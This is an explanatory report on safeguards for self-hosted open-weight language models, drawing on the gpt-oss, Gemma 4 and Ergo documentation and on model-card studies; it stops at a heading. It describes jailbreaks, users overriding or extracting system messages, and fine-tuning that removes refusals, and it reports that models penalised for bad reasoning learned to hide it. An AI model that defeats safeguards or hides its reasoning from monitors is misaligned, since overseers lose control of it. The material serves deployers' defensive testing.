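# Safety guardrails and recommended precautions for deploying open-weight language models

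## What changes when a company runs a downloaded language model itself?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. OpenAI, which mostly sells access to closed models, released two open-weight models in August 2025.

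A downloaded model can run on modest hardware. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of its two models takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, while the larger fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor. A company that owns suitable hardware needs no OpenAI account or connection to OpenAI's servers.

People often call these models open source, usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few limits on what others do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) notes that most publishers of model weights withhold the training code and data. Some, including Meta, also attach restrictive licence conditions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires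 a detailed account of the training data, and found that none supplied one. A company that downloads one of these models can test and change it, but usually cannot find out what data it was trained on.

### One request, two routes

Suppose a hotel chain puts an assistant on its website, and a guest types a question. If the chain rents a closed model, its server sends the message to the provider with a key that identifies the chain's account. The provider may have verified the chain's identity and can limit the number of requests it makes. A filter checks the message for prohibited content or signs of an attack. Then the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests, writes an answer, and a second filter checks that answer before it goes back. The provider also looks for patterns of abuse across many requests and can close the accounts of the customers responsible. When it fixes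 a fault in the model or a filter, every customer gets the fix at once.

Providers differ in which of these controls they use and how much they disclose about them, but the sequence is typical, and the provider runs nearly all of it.

Now suppose the chain downloads an open-weight model and runs it with nothing added. The guest's message goes to the chain's server and straight into the model. The chain no longer has the provider's account check, either of the two filters, the abuse monitoring or the central updates. The only remaining safeguard is whatever refusals the publisher trained into the model. Nobody outside the company sees the exchange, which is a large part of the attraction for a firm with sensitive data, but also means that nobody outside will notice when something goes wrong.

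Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe the same loss from the publisher's side in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, produced jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models. They adapted an earlier framework for frontier models in general and found that several of its measures stop working once the weights are public: identity checks on users, restrictions on what goes into and out of the model, oversight of where and how it runs, and the option of rolling a release back. OpenAI similarly warns that some deployers will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections around the models it serves itself.

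The chain can rebuild much of this by putting its own filters around the model, requiring guests to log in, and keeping logs. As a middle course, it can rent the open-weight model from a cloud company, which may supply some of the missing steps. But the model will run without any of these measures, so someone has to decide to add them.

Hosted models also warrant some caution. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a high rate. A provider's filters are also general and don't cover the hotel chain's refund rules or which guest may see which booking, so a careful deployer of a closed model still has safety work to do, though less than a company running its own model.

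### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, so they remain in the model after a company downloads it. OpenAI built two into gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the training data, and later trained the models to refuse a wide range of harmful requests. System-level safeguards are outside the weights and include access limits, monitoring and filters. Guardrails are system-level safeguards that check or limit what enters the model, what leaves it or what it may do. Some are simple rules, and others are guard models, which are separate models that label text as allowed or not.

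Model-level safeguards are part of the model file, so every deployer starts with them, but anyone who has the file can change them. The most common way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to alter its behaviour. A malicious user might fine-tune a model to stop it refusing requests. Even well-meant fine-tuning, such as a hospital training a model on clinical notes, can weaken the safety training. A model changed in any of these ways is called a derivative, and it is not guaranteed to behave like the original.

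System-level safeguards stay on the machine of whoever runs them, so they do not come with a downloaded model. A deployer has the publisher's safeguards only if the publisher releases them separately and the deployer installs them.

The weights usually come with a model card, a document that describes the model's uses, tests, limits and risks. For a hosted product, the publisher may instead write a "system card", which covers both the model and the protections around it. OpenAI says it published a model card for gpt-oss, rather than a system card, because many different parties will build the models into their own systems and decide how to keep those systems safe.

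### Who controls what

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, held a workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub in April 2024 to sort out who those parties are. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, set out the results. Their map runs from the makers of chips and datasets to the social networks where AI-generated content ends up. Five roles matter most for safety after a release. (Their "model provider" is here the publisher, their "model adapter" the modifier, and their "app developer" the deployer.)

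| Party | What it does | What it can control | Where its control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Trains the model and releases the weights | Training data, trained refusals, tests before release, licence, model card, the decision to release | Copies that others have downloaded |
| Modifier | Fine-tunes, merges, compresses or otherwise changes released weights | What the change does to the safeguards, tests and documentation of the derivative | The derivative, once others have it |
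| Host | Distributes weights or runs models for others | Which models it carries; monitoring and account closure where it runs the model itself | Models that people run elsewhere |
| Deployer | Runs the model in a product or internal service | Choice of model and version, guardrails, access, logs, channels for complaints | Anything outside its own system |
| User | Puts requests to the product | What to ask, what to do with the answer, whether to report a fault | The model and guardrails behind the product |

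The paper's example of this division is sexual images of real people made without their consent. A publisher can screen its training data, and publishers and modifiers can both add content filters. A host can remove models tailored to making such images. A deployer can add detection and a way for users to report abuse. Which of these measures helps depends on the incident, and no single party controls all of them, whereas one company often does with a closed model.

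A host that runs a model for its customers can monitor use almost as closely as a closed provider can, but if it only offers the file, it sees the download and nothing afterwards. Srikumar and colleagues add that a host enforces its rules through user accounts, so it can enforce them more effectively against people who upload models than against people who download them.

One company often holds several roles. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records and puts the result on its website is both a modifier and a deployer, with the duties of both. More trouble arises when the roles are split between parties and each assumes that another has dealt with a problem. Srikumar and colleagues cite research in which no one took responsibility for this reason, and they note that sparse documentation makes this worse.

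### No recall, and fixes only for those who install them

A publisher can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. If it deletes the file from its website, every existing copy and derivative keeps working. It can withdraw support or change the licence for later versions, but Srikumar and colleagues observe that it cannot decommission the systems other people have built on the weights.

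When the publisher of an open-weight model repairs a fault, it releases a new file, which helps only the deployers who hear about it, download it and replace the old version. A deployer that has fine-tuned the old version must also repeat the fine-tuning and test the result again. Tse and colleagues add that when many products are built on a few popular base models, one unrepaired flaw turns up in all of them.

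Some deployers may not know that a warning concerns them, because someone can adapt and rename a model, which then passes from product to product with no disclosure of its origin. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this problem in a joint report with another US congressional committee on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees argue against reliance on Chinese technology, but derivatives are just as hard to trace wherever a model comes from. Replacing a model can be slow even for a company that knows exactly what it runs. The food-delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

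### Why companies do it anyway

The first reason is money. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. Its report put the average price of open models at about $0.13 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against $0.70 for closed models, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a news account by the Chinese outlet 观察者网. These are market prices, and a company with its own servers also pays for hardware and staff to maintain it. In the developer survey that Mozilla published, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, which 27% of 1,411 respondents cited. Security, privacy or compliance concerns came next at 26%, followed by maintenance and updates at 24%.

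The second reason is privacy, because a company that runs the model itself need not send its customers' data to an outside provider. The third is customisation. Airbnb itself runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, IANS reports. In the Menlo report, only 10% of AI developers did further training on a model, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Many companies that customise a model will therefore depend on another firm to take care with the model's safety training.

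Use of open-weight models grew fast in 2026, but no published figure isolates the companies that run them on their own machines. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that their share of business traffic at the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks defines this measure to cover models that it hosts, so the rise shows a preference for open-weight models but excludes self-hosting. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the share at Vercel, another company that routes requests to models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The Menlo report put the share of open models at 19%, up from 11%. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that in August 2026 they were still far from the norm in large companies, except in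 some niches, and were more popular in highly regulated industries.

Spending figures probably omit much self-hosting. Airbnb and DoorDash told the congressional committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed.

### Two risks with different remedies

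The hotel chain's assistant might invent a refund rule, reveal another guest's booking or give dangerous advice to someone in distress. A guest might also deliberately misuse it. In all these cases the request passes through the chain's server, so the chain can filter requests, limit access, keep logs, and find and correct the fault.

A person who wants help with a crime doesn't need the hotel's website. They can download the same weights, remove the refusals and run the model on their own hardware. The hotel chain's guardrails, however good they are, have no effect on that copy because they run on a different machine.

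Srikumar and colleagues similarly distinguish reckless use, which comes from ignorance or poor judgement, from deliberate misuse. They treat reckless use mainly as a matter of product safety, while deliberate misuse may also call for public-safety measures outside the AI industry, such as security protocols in biological laboratories. For a deployer, it matters more whose machine the model runs on than whether the user means harm, since a guest who abuses the hotel's assistant means harm but is still subject to its guardrails. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about guard models, which anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable or bypass but which still help to prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated abusers.

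The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, stress that the largest models take serious hardware and skill to run and fine-tune, which limits the number of potential attackers. But they concede that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people with fewer resources to download.

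Most measures against private misuse are up to other parties. A publisher can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, test how someone could modify the model to cause harm, or decide not to release it. A host can take down derivatives built for harm. Because prevention will sometimes fail once weights are public, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for tools that trace harmful models already in circulation.

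## What do model cards tell deployers to do?

A company deciding which safeguards to add to a downloaded model will usually start with the model card, but how much the card helps depends on the publisher. Some passages give instructions that an engineer could carry out the same day. Others give the deployer a duty without explaining how to fulfil it, or report only that tests went well. OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Amazon have all published such passages in documents accompanying open-weight models. Finding out how common each kind is would take a survey of hundreds of cards, but a close reading of a few is enough to separate the advice a deployer can act on from the rest.

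### The warning at the front of OpenAI's card

OpenAI published the card for its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion. As a model card, it covers the models, not the systems that others build around them. Unless otherwise noted, the results describe the models with their original weights, which is roughly what the hotel chain would have on its server on the first day.

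The introduction warns that deployers will need extra safeguards "in some contexts." This is sound but hard to use, because OpenAI doesn't list those contexts there, or the protections a deployer would have to match. The hotel chain can't tell from it whether a public website assistant needs a filter on incoming messages, on answers, or on both. The card gives more useful advice later, next to the test results.

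### How the models respond to harmful requests

OpenAI tested both models on requests for content that its policies forbid, such as hateful material or help with crime. A language model graded the answers against those policies. The score is the share of answers it did not flag as unsafe, so 1.000 is perfect.

Both models scored at least 0.947 in every category of OpenAI's older set of requests. OpenAI gives this little weight because its recent models do so well on the older set that it no longer shows whether safety is improving, and the company plans to stop publishing it. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, has longer, deliberately harder conversations that are closer to real use. Scores on it are lower and vary much more by subject. The table gives some of them, along with results from the other tests discussed below. It also includes o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

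| Test (higher is better) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard conversations: non-violent wrongdoing | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Hard conversations: violent wrongdoing | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 |
| Hard conversations: sexual content involving minors | 0.967 | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Hard conversations: instructions for self-harm | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.901 |
| Known jailbreaks: non-violent crime | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
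| Keeping the system message secret from the user | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Obeying the system message when the user tries to override it | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| Withholding a phrase that the developer message forbids | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
| Withholding a password in the developer message | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

The larger model gave an unsafe answer about 31% of the time in the hard conversations about non-violent wrongdoing. This rate doesn't predict what the hotel chain will see, because few guests will ask for such things and OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty. The grader also applied OpenAI's policy, which doesn't cover refunds or bookings. The figures do show where the trained refusals are weakest, and so where an added filter would help most.

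These scores can also affect which model a company chooses. A company might prefer gpt-oss-20b because it runs on cheaper hardware. It does worse than the larger model on sexual content involving minors and on violent wrongdoing, but slightly better on personal data (0.921 against 0.888) and extremism (0.951 against 0.932). Neither model is safer in every category, so the company needs to compare them on the categories that matter for its product.

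OpenAI concludes that the two models generally perform on par with o4-mini on forbidden content, and often better in the hard conversations. This comparison covers only the models, but customers who used o4-mini through OpenAI also got the company's system-level protections. Products built on models with the same score can therefore differ considerably in safety.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce something it would normally refuse. OpenAI added known jailbreaks to harmful requests in four subject areas and graded the answers in the same way. The larger model scored between 0.979 and 0.993, and the smaller one between 0.960 and 0.982. A deployer who read only these scores would expect the models to refuse more reliably than they did in the hard conversations. The test also used only jailbreaks that OpenAI knew about in August 2025, and people have had more than a year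 since then to find new ones.

### When the user contradicts the system message

Companies usually control a chat model through a system message, which is text that the model receives before each conversation and that the user doesn't normally see. A hotel chain might use it to state its refund rules and forbid the assistant from discussing other guests. If a guest then tells the assistant to ignore its rules, the model has to follow either the system message or the guest.

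OpenAI trained gpt-oss to settle such conflicts by rank. System messages rank highest, followed by messages from the application's developer and then those from the user. The model's own earlier messages and results from tools such as web search rank lowest. OpenAI collected examples in which messages of different rank conflicted and trained the models to follow the higher-ranked one. A host that runs gpt-oss for other companies can put its own rules in the system message and let its customers write developer messages, so that a customer can't simply cancel the host's rules. A company that runs the model itself writes both kinds of message.

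The models are less reliable at following the ranking than at refusing. In one test, users tried to get the model to reveal its system message. gpt-oss-120b failed about 17% of the time, gpt-oss-20b about 12% and o4-mini less than 1%. In another test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say so anyway. gpt-oss-120b failed 22% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 36% and o4-mini 8%.

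In the second test, which OpenAI calls "prompt injection hijacking", the attack comes from the user. Prompt injection more often means an instruction hidden in a document, web page or message that the model reads. The published tests cover conflicts between user messages and system or developer messages, so a company whose assistant reads web pages or incoming email can't use them to estimate the risk from hidden instructions.

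OpenAI's gpt-oss models resist known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but they are worse at stopping users from overriding a system message, and the company doesn't know why. It warns that developers may therefore get less protection from a system message in gpt-oss than OpenAI gets from one in o4-mini. As a remedy, it mentions that developers can fine-tune the models to withstand the jailbreaks they encounter. This is an advantage of having the weights, but fine-tuning requires examples of attacks and people who know how to train a model, and it can weaken the existing safety training.

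The hotel chain can take simpler precautions. If roughly one in six attempts to extract the system message succeeds, the message should contain nothing that would cause harm if a guest published it. The booking system should also check who is asking before the assistant can retrieve a booking, so that a guest who talks the model out of its rules still can't see anyone else's reservation.

The ranking also depends on correct use of harmony, the format OpenAI trained the models on, which labels each message with its sender's role. OpenAI describes correct use of the format as critical to getting the best out of the models. If a deployer's software combines the system message and the guest's question into one piece of text, the model no longer has the labels it learned to rank by. Formatting is easy to get wrong, and a mistake could make test results look worse than the model is, so anyone who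 builds their own software around gpt-oss should check it before running any safety tests.

### Showing the model's reasoning to users

The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Some products display such reasoning to reassure users or give them something to read while they wait. OpenAI says developers "should not directly show chains of thought to users of their applications" unless they first filter, moderate or summarise the text.

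In earlier research, OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning can help detect misbehaviour, but that models directly penalised for "bad thoughts" during training could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave. It therefore put no direct pressure on gpt-oss to make its reasoning look acceptable. OpenAI says it hopes deployers will set up monitors that read the reasoning for signs of trouble. But the reasoning may include invented facts or language that breaks OpenAI's own content policies, so deployers shouldn't show it to customers raw.

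This advice is easy to follow and check. The harmony format puts the reasoning and the final answer in separate channels, so the hotel chain can program its server to forward only the final answer. A tester can then confirm that no reasoning reaches a guest's browser. A third channel carries the model's tool calls and sometimes an outline of what it plans to do next. The chain has to decide separately whether guests should see these.

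### Wrong facts and medical questions

For a business, wrong answers to ordinary questions may matter more than jailbreaks. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models without web search on SimpleQA, a set of four thousand factual questions with short answers. The larger model got 17% right and 78% wrong, and the smaller one got fewer than 7% right and 91% wrong. The questions are hard, and o4-mini also got 75% wrong. On questions about people, based on publicly available facts, the two gpt-oss models gave wrong answers 49% and 53% of the time.

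OpenAI explains the scores by saying that smaller models know less about the world and tend to make more things up, and that looking things up reduces the problem. A deployer can also read this as advice. For example, a hotel assistant that receives the hotel's current policies with every question is much less likely to invent a check-out time than one that answers from memory.

The card's health guidance is harder to act on. The larger gpt-oss model scored 57.6% on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, close to the 59.8% of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter, but it also says that gpt-oss is no substitute for a doctor and is not intended for diagnosing or treating disease.

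A clinic considering gpt-oss for answering patients' questions thus finds both encouragement and a disclaimer that excludes diagnosis. It is unclear from the disclaimer whether explaining a test result counts as information or as part of a diagnosis. The scores on the hardest HealthBench conversations are a better guide to how cautious to be. The larger model scored 30.0% on them and the smaller one 10.8%, a gap that should rule out the smaller model for many medical purposes, regardless of how the clinic labels them.

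### One model with two cards

Gemma 4 is a family of open-weight models from Google in five sizes, the smallest for phones and the largest for workstations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card on the largest model's page, specifies three settings that control how the models pick the next word. It recommends putting images before text and audio after it. In long conversations, deployers must leave the model's earlier reasoning out of the history, except around tool calls.

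The safety results are much less exact. Google DeepMind tested the models for child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It reports "minimal policy violations" at every model size, large improvements over earlier Gemma models and few unjustified refusals, but gives no rates or number of prompts. By contrast, it reports the largest model's score on a mathematics competition as 89.2% in the same card.

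Google DeepMind tested Gemma without safety filters, which is the right condition for deployers who download the weights and start with no filters. But it described the results for models of very different sizes with a single phrase, which can hide differences between them. On OpenAI's test with a forbidden phrase in the developer message, gpt-oss-120b failed 9% of the time and gpt-oss-20b failed 34% of the time. If Gemma's models differ by size in a similar way, a company choosing a small one for a phone app can't learn that from the word "minimal".

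Google DeepMind releases each model in a pre-trained form, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned form, which has had further training to follow requests. It says the benchmark scores are for the instruction-tuned models but doesn't say which form the safety results cover. A deployer who fine-tunes the pre-trained form therefore shouldn't assume that "minimal" applies to it.

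In the ethics and safety section of Gemma 4's model card, Google DeepMind doesn't ask deployers to do anything. The section opens with the claim that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". This is reassuring about the testing, but it doesn't mean that Gemma 4 got the same results, and it doesn't cover any protections that Google runs around the models it hosts.

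Companies can also get the model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which hosts it. NVIDIA's *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026) gives the release date as 2 April 2026 and states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. The card repeats much of Google's technical guidance and adds some precautions.

The most useful addition is NVIDIA's advice on testing. The company says that putting a model into a larger system, fine-tuned or not, "requires additional testing using use-case-specific data". It recommends the V-model, an engineering method that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing, and repeated tests of both the parts and the whole system before deployment. So the hotel chain should test both the bare model and the finished assistant with guests' questions, and repeat those tests after fine-tuning. NVIDIA doesn't say what result would be good enough.

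NVIDIA writes that trustworthy AI is "a shared responsibility" and that developers should "work with their internal model team" to make sure that the model meets the requirements of their industry and use, and that it "addresses unforeseen product misuse". This assumes that the company has such a team, and the Menlo survey suggests that many don't. Nobody can write a test in advance for unforeseen misuse, but NVIDIA could have asked companies to prepare for it by keeping logs, giving users a way to report problems and giving someone the authority to switch the assistant off.

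Some of the wording doesn't fit the model. NVIDIA warns that if an input image includes people or personal health information, "the image or video generated" will not blur them, but Gemma 4 generates only text, as NVIDIA states earlier. The warning presumably comes from a template for other kinds of model. It does no harm here, but it suggests that NVIDIA didn't write every precaution with this model in mind.

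NVIDIA doesn't recommend a guard model or rule out any uses. It explains how to turn on the model's reasoning but doesn't say whether to show that reasoning to users, which is the subject of OpenAI's most definite advice.

### Precautions inside a licence

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and multi-step tasks, on 1 December 2026. Some of its precautions are in a use policy that is part of the licence. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), published the day after the release, covers the terms for German readers.

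Anyone who uses Ergo for consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law must provide human oversight, run tests and inform the end users. Amazon does not intend the model for people under 18, and has not designed or tested it for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. In Cornelißen's reading, a company that builds such a system anyway bears the risk alone. The policy also forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. Altered versions that bypass them were already circulating on the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Cornelißen wrote, a day after the release.

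These terms are conditions of use, so a deployer that ignores them breaches the licence, whatever the practical consequences. They are more definite about permitted uses than anything in NVIDIA's card. The age limit alone could rule out the model for the hotel chain, because its website is open to families and the chain can't easily tell whether a visitor is a parent or a fifteen-year-old.

The instructions are much less specific about how to comply. "Human oversight" could mean that an employee reads each decision before it takes effect, or that a manager looks over the totals once a month. The difference will matter in practice because the uses that Amazon (2026) advertises are close to consequential decisions. Amazon suggests that legal teams could use Ergo to check documents against a policy, and it shows the model sorting a weekend's customer support email with no human input. Sorting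 email is probably not a consequential decision, but a company could gradually extend the assistant's duties until it was rejecting customers' legal claims, which might be.

### Five kinds of wording

The passages in these documents fall into five kinds. A general disclaimer states a limit without saying what to do about it. A transfer of duty makes the deployer responsible for an outcome but doesn't specify how to achieve it. A specific instruction describes an action that someone could check. Some passages offer a safeguard that the publisher supplies for deployers to use, and others discuss safety without giving advice. Most documents contain several of these kinds, so the table sorts passages instead of whole cards.

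| Passage | Source | Kind | What a deployer can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss is not for diagnosing or treating disease | OpenAI, August 2025 | General disclaimer | Rule out clear cases; decide the borderline ones itself |
| Ergo is neither designed nor tested for high-risk uses under the EU AI Act | Cornelißen, on Amazon's policy of December 2026 | General disclaimer | Choose another model, or assume that no relevant testing exists |
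| Some deployers will need extra safeguards | OpenAI | Transfer of duty | Work out which protections a hosted model would have had |
| Developers should make sure the model suits their industry and addresses unforeseen misuse | NVIDIA, April 2026 | Transfer of duty | Write its own requirements and tests |
| Test the whole system with data from the intended use | NVIDIA | Specific instruction, with no pass mark | Collect the data, run the tests, set the pass mark |
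| Do not show raw reasoning to users | OpenAI | Specific instruction | Forward only the final answer and check that nothing else gets through |
| Provide human oversight, tests and notices for consequential decisions | Cornelißen, on Amazon's policy | Specific instruction, loosely worded | Define who reviews what, and when |
| System messages outrank developer and user messages | OpenAI | Supplied safeguard | Use the harmony format; don't rely on the ranking alone |
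| "Minimal policy violations" | Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 | No advice | Measure the rate itself |

A safeguard supplied with a model can be less reliable than an instruction to the deployer. OpenAI's ranking of messages comes with the weights and takes the deployer almost no work, but in one test it failed more than a third of the time on the smaller model. The instruction about reasoning takes a little programming, but it works every time when a deployer follows it properly. The ranking is safe to use because OpenAI published its failure rates alongside it, so deployers know to add another safeguard.

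Disclaimers have some value. An employer is better off knowing if a publisher has not tested a model for hiring. But a disclaimer is a problem when it replaces information that the publisher has and could share.

### Who is in a position to know

NVIDIA's sentence about internal model teams is open to two readings, and both have something to them.

The first reading is that the sentence gives the job to deployers because only they know the context needed to do it. Google can't test whether a hotel's assistant reveals bookings, because it has never seen the booking system. It also doesn't know the refund rules, the local consumer law, the languages guests write in or how many of them are children. Its safety tests cover five subjects and would not catch an assistant that gives one guest another guest's room number. Instructions covering every possible product would be enormous and mostly irrelevant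 to any one reader.

The second reading is that only the publisher knows the model, because it chose the training data, decided what the model should refuse and saw where the model failed in testing. A deployer can put questions to the model and look at the answers, but without that background it has little to guide what it tests. For example, three entries about testing data in the same NVIDIA card read "Undisclosed". A publisher that withholds this knowledge and then asks deployers to make sure the model is suitable has given them a task without the information they need to do it.

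NVIDIA's position is more awkward than either reading suggests because, as a host, it knows less than Google about how the model was developed and less than the hotel chain about the product. It can pass on what Google published and remind developers to test, and it largely does both.

Each reading is partly right. The deployer has to run the final tests because only it has the complete system. The publisher has to say where the model tends to fail, or every deployer would have to repeat the same work to find out. OpenAI did this when it reported that gpt-oss is weak at sticking to a system message. It gave failure rates and only broad descriptions of the attacks, which answers the objection that such details help attackers. An attacker who can retry freely gains little from learning that an attempt succeeds one time in five, but a deployer deciding where to focus its testing gains a lot.

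### Turning a warning into a test

NVIDIA's advice to test with "use-case-specific data" could be written as a test that the hotel chain can pass or fail. For a single risk, that test might read as follows.

> Before launch, testers logged in as one guest make 300 varied attempts to get another guest's booking details from the finished assistant, in every language the website offers. If any attempt succeeds, the assistant does not launch. The testers repeat the test after any change to the model, the system message, the filters or the connection to the booking system. The head of customer service signs the result and keeps the transcripts.

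If the assistant withstands all 300 attempts, that is fairly good evidence that it gives way less than 1% of the time. An assistant that gave way in 1% of such attempts, each independent of the others, would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through all 300 without a failure. With only 30 attempts, the same assistant would pass about 74% of the time, so the chain would learn very little from a clean result. A company that gets thousands of questions a day may decide that even 1% is too high, and would then need more attempts.

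The calculation covers only attempts like the ones in the test. If the testers all ask politely, a clean result is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a real guest who tries to override the system message. A hotel chain that runs gpt-oss would know from OpenAI's figures to include plenty of override attempts. The phrase "minimal policy violations" gives no such guidance for Gemma 4, so a chain that runs it would have to use part of its testing to find the model's weaknesses.

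## How complete is the safety information in model cards?

OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Amazon are large companies with safety staff, so their documents may be better than most. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of models, the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found a model card for 99.6% of them, an explicit licence for 85.0%, "safety-specific fields" for 75.2% and a use policy for only 21.2%.

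Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related words in each card, as a rough measure of how thoroughly it covers risk, and compared the counts with downloads. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the counts. The publisher mattered much more. Cards for Meta's and Google's models tended to contain many of the words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. They conclude that publishers follow their own habits, which user demand does little to change.

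### What a keyword count can show

The search terms follow a list of generative AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency, and fall into twelve groups. Some, such as "malware" and "disinformation", rarely turn up in a card that doesn't discuss risk. Others are ordinary words. Here are two invented passages of the kind a card might contain:

> The model has strong coding capabilities and can interact with tools in many environments. We trained it partly on synthetic data.

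> The model refused 95% of jailbreak attempts in a test of 400 prompts.

The first passage discloses no risk but matches five of the twelve groups. "Capabilities" counts towards both weapons and information security, "interact" towards unhealthy relations between people and AI, "environments" towards environmental damage, and "synthetic" towards obscene and abusive content. The second passage reports a result that a deployer could use, but it matches none of the groups because the lists omit "jailbreak", "refuse" and even "safety".

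This probably distorted the results. The two most common groups were information security, with 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with 256. They are also the only two groups whose lists include a form of "capabilities", which publishers routinely use to advertise their models. It is unlikely that half of all popular model cards discuss weapons of mass destruction. The 75.2% figure is no more reliable, because Chae and colleagues don't define "safety-specific fields" separately. If one matching word is enough to count as a field, readers can learn very little about safety from the figure.

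The figures for cards and licences don't depend on the word lists, so they remain valid. The figure for use policies also remains valid, but it excludes Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen. Chae and colleagues left that policy out because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen accounts for 19.2% of the sample, so including the policy would nearly double the figure, to 40.4%. Leaving it out makes sense for deployers, because someone who reads only the card and licence wouldn't learn that the policy exists.

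The finding on popularity is weaker because accidental matches add noise, which can hide a real relationship, and all 500 models were already very popular. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,909 models and found a median card length of 451 words among the most-downloaded tenth, against 234 among the bottom 80%. The two results can both be true, since popular models may have longer cards than obscure ones even if rank within the top 500 makes no difference. Wu and colleagues measured length, code examples and links, not safety content, so neither study gives a deployer reason to treat downloads as a sign of good safety information.

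Other evidence is needed to establish the publisher's role. Chae and colleagues compared the full text of the cards as well as the keywords, and found that cards from the same publisher were similar. But the cards would be similar anyway if they shared a template and a product name.

### What closer reading found

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the reports and model cards for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. The documents for six families mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Those for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 covered it in one to three sentences, while those for IBM's Granite 3.3 had a whole section on it. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the weights. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's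 GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard they looked for. Casper and colleagues stress that a publisher may have used a safeguard without reporting it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose. Among publishers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Meta was in the lower group even though it did well in the keyword count. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the index covers much more than safety, including training data, computing and use after release. A company can fill its model cards with safety vocabulary and still be secretive about how it made the model.

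The average score across all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New scoring criteria and newly added companies may explain some of the drop, but Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding facts they had published before. Companies usually reported risk tests, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them.

### Why estimates run from 5% to 75%

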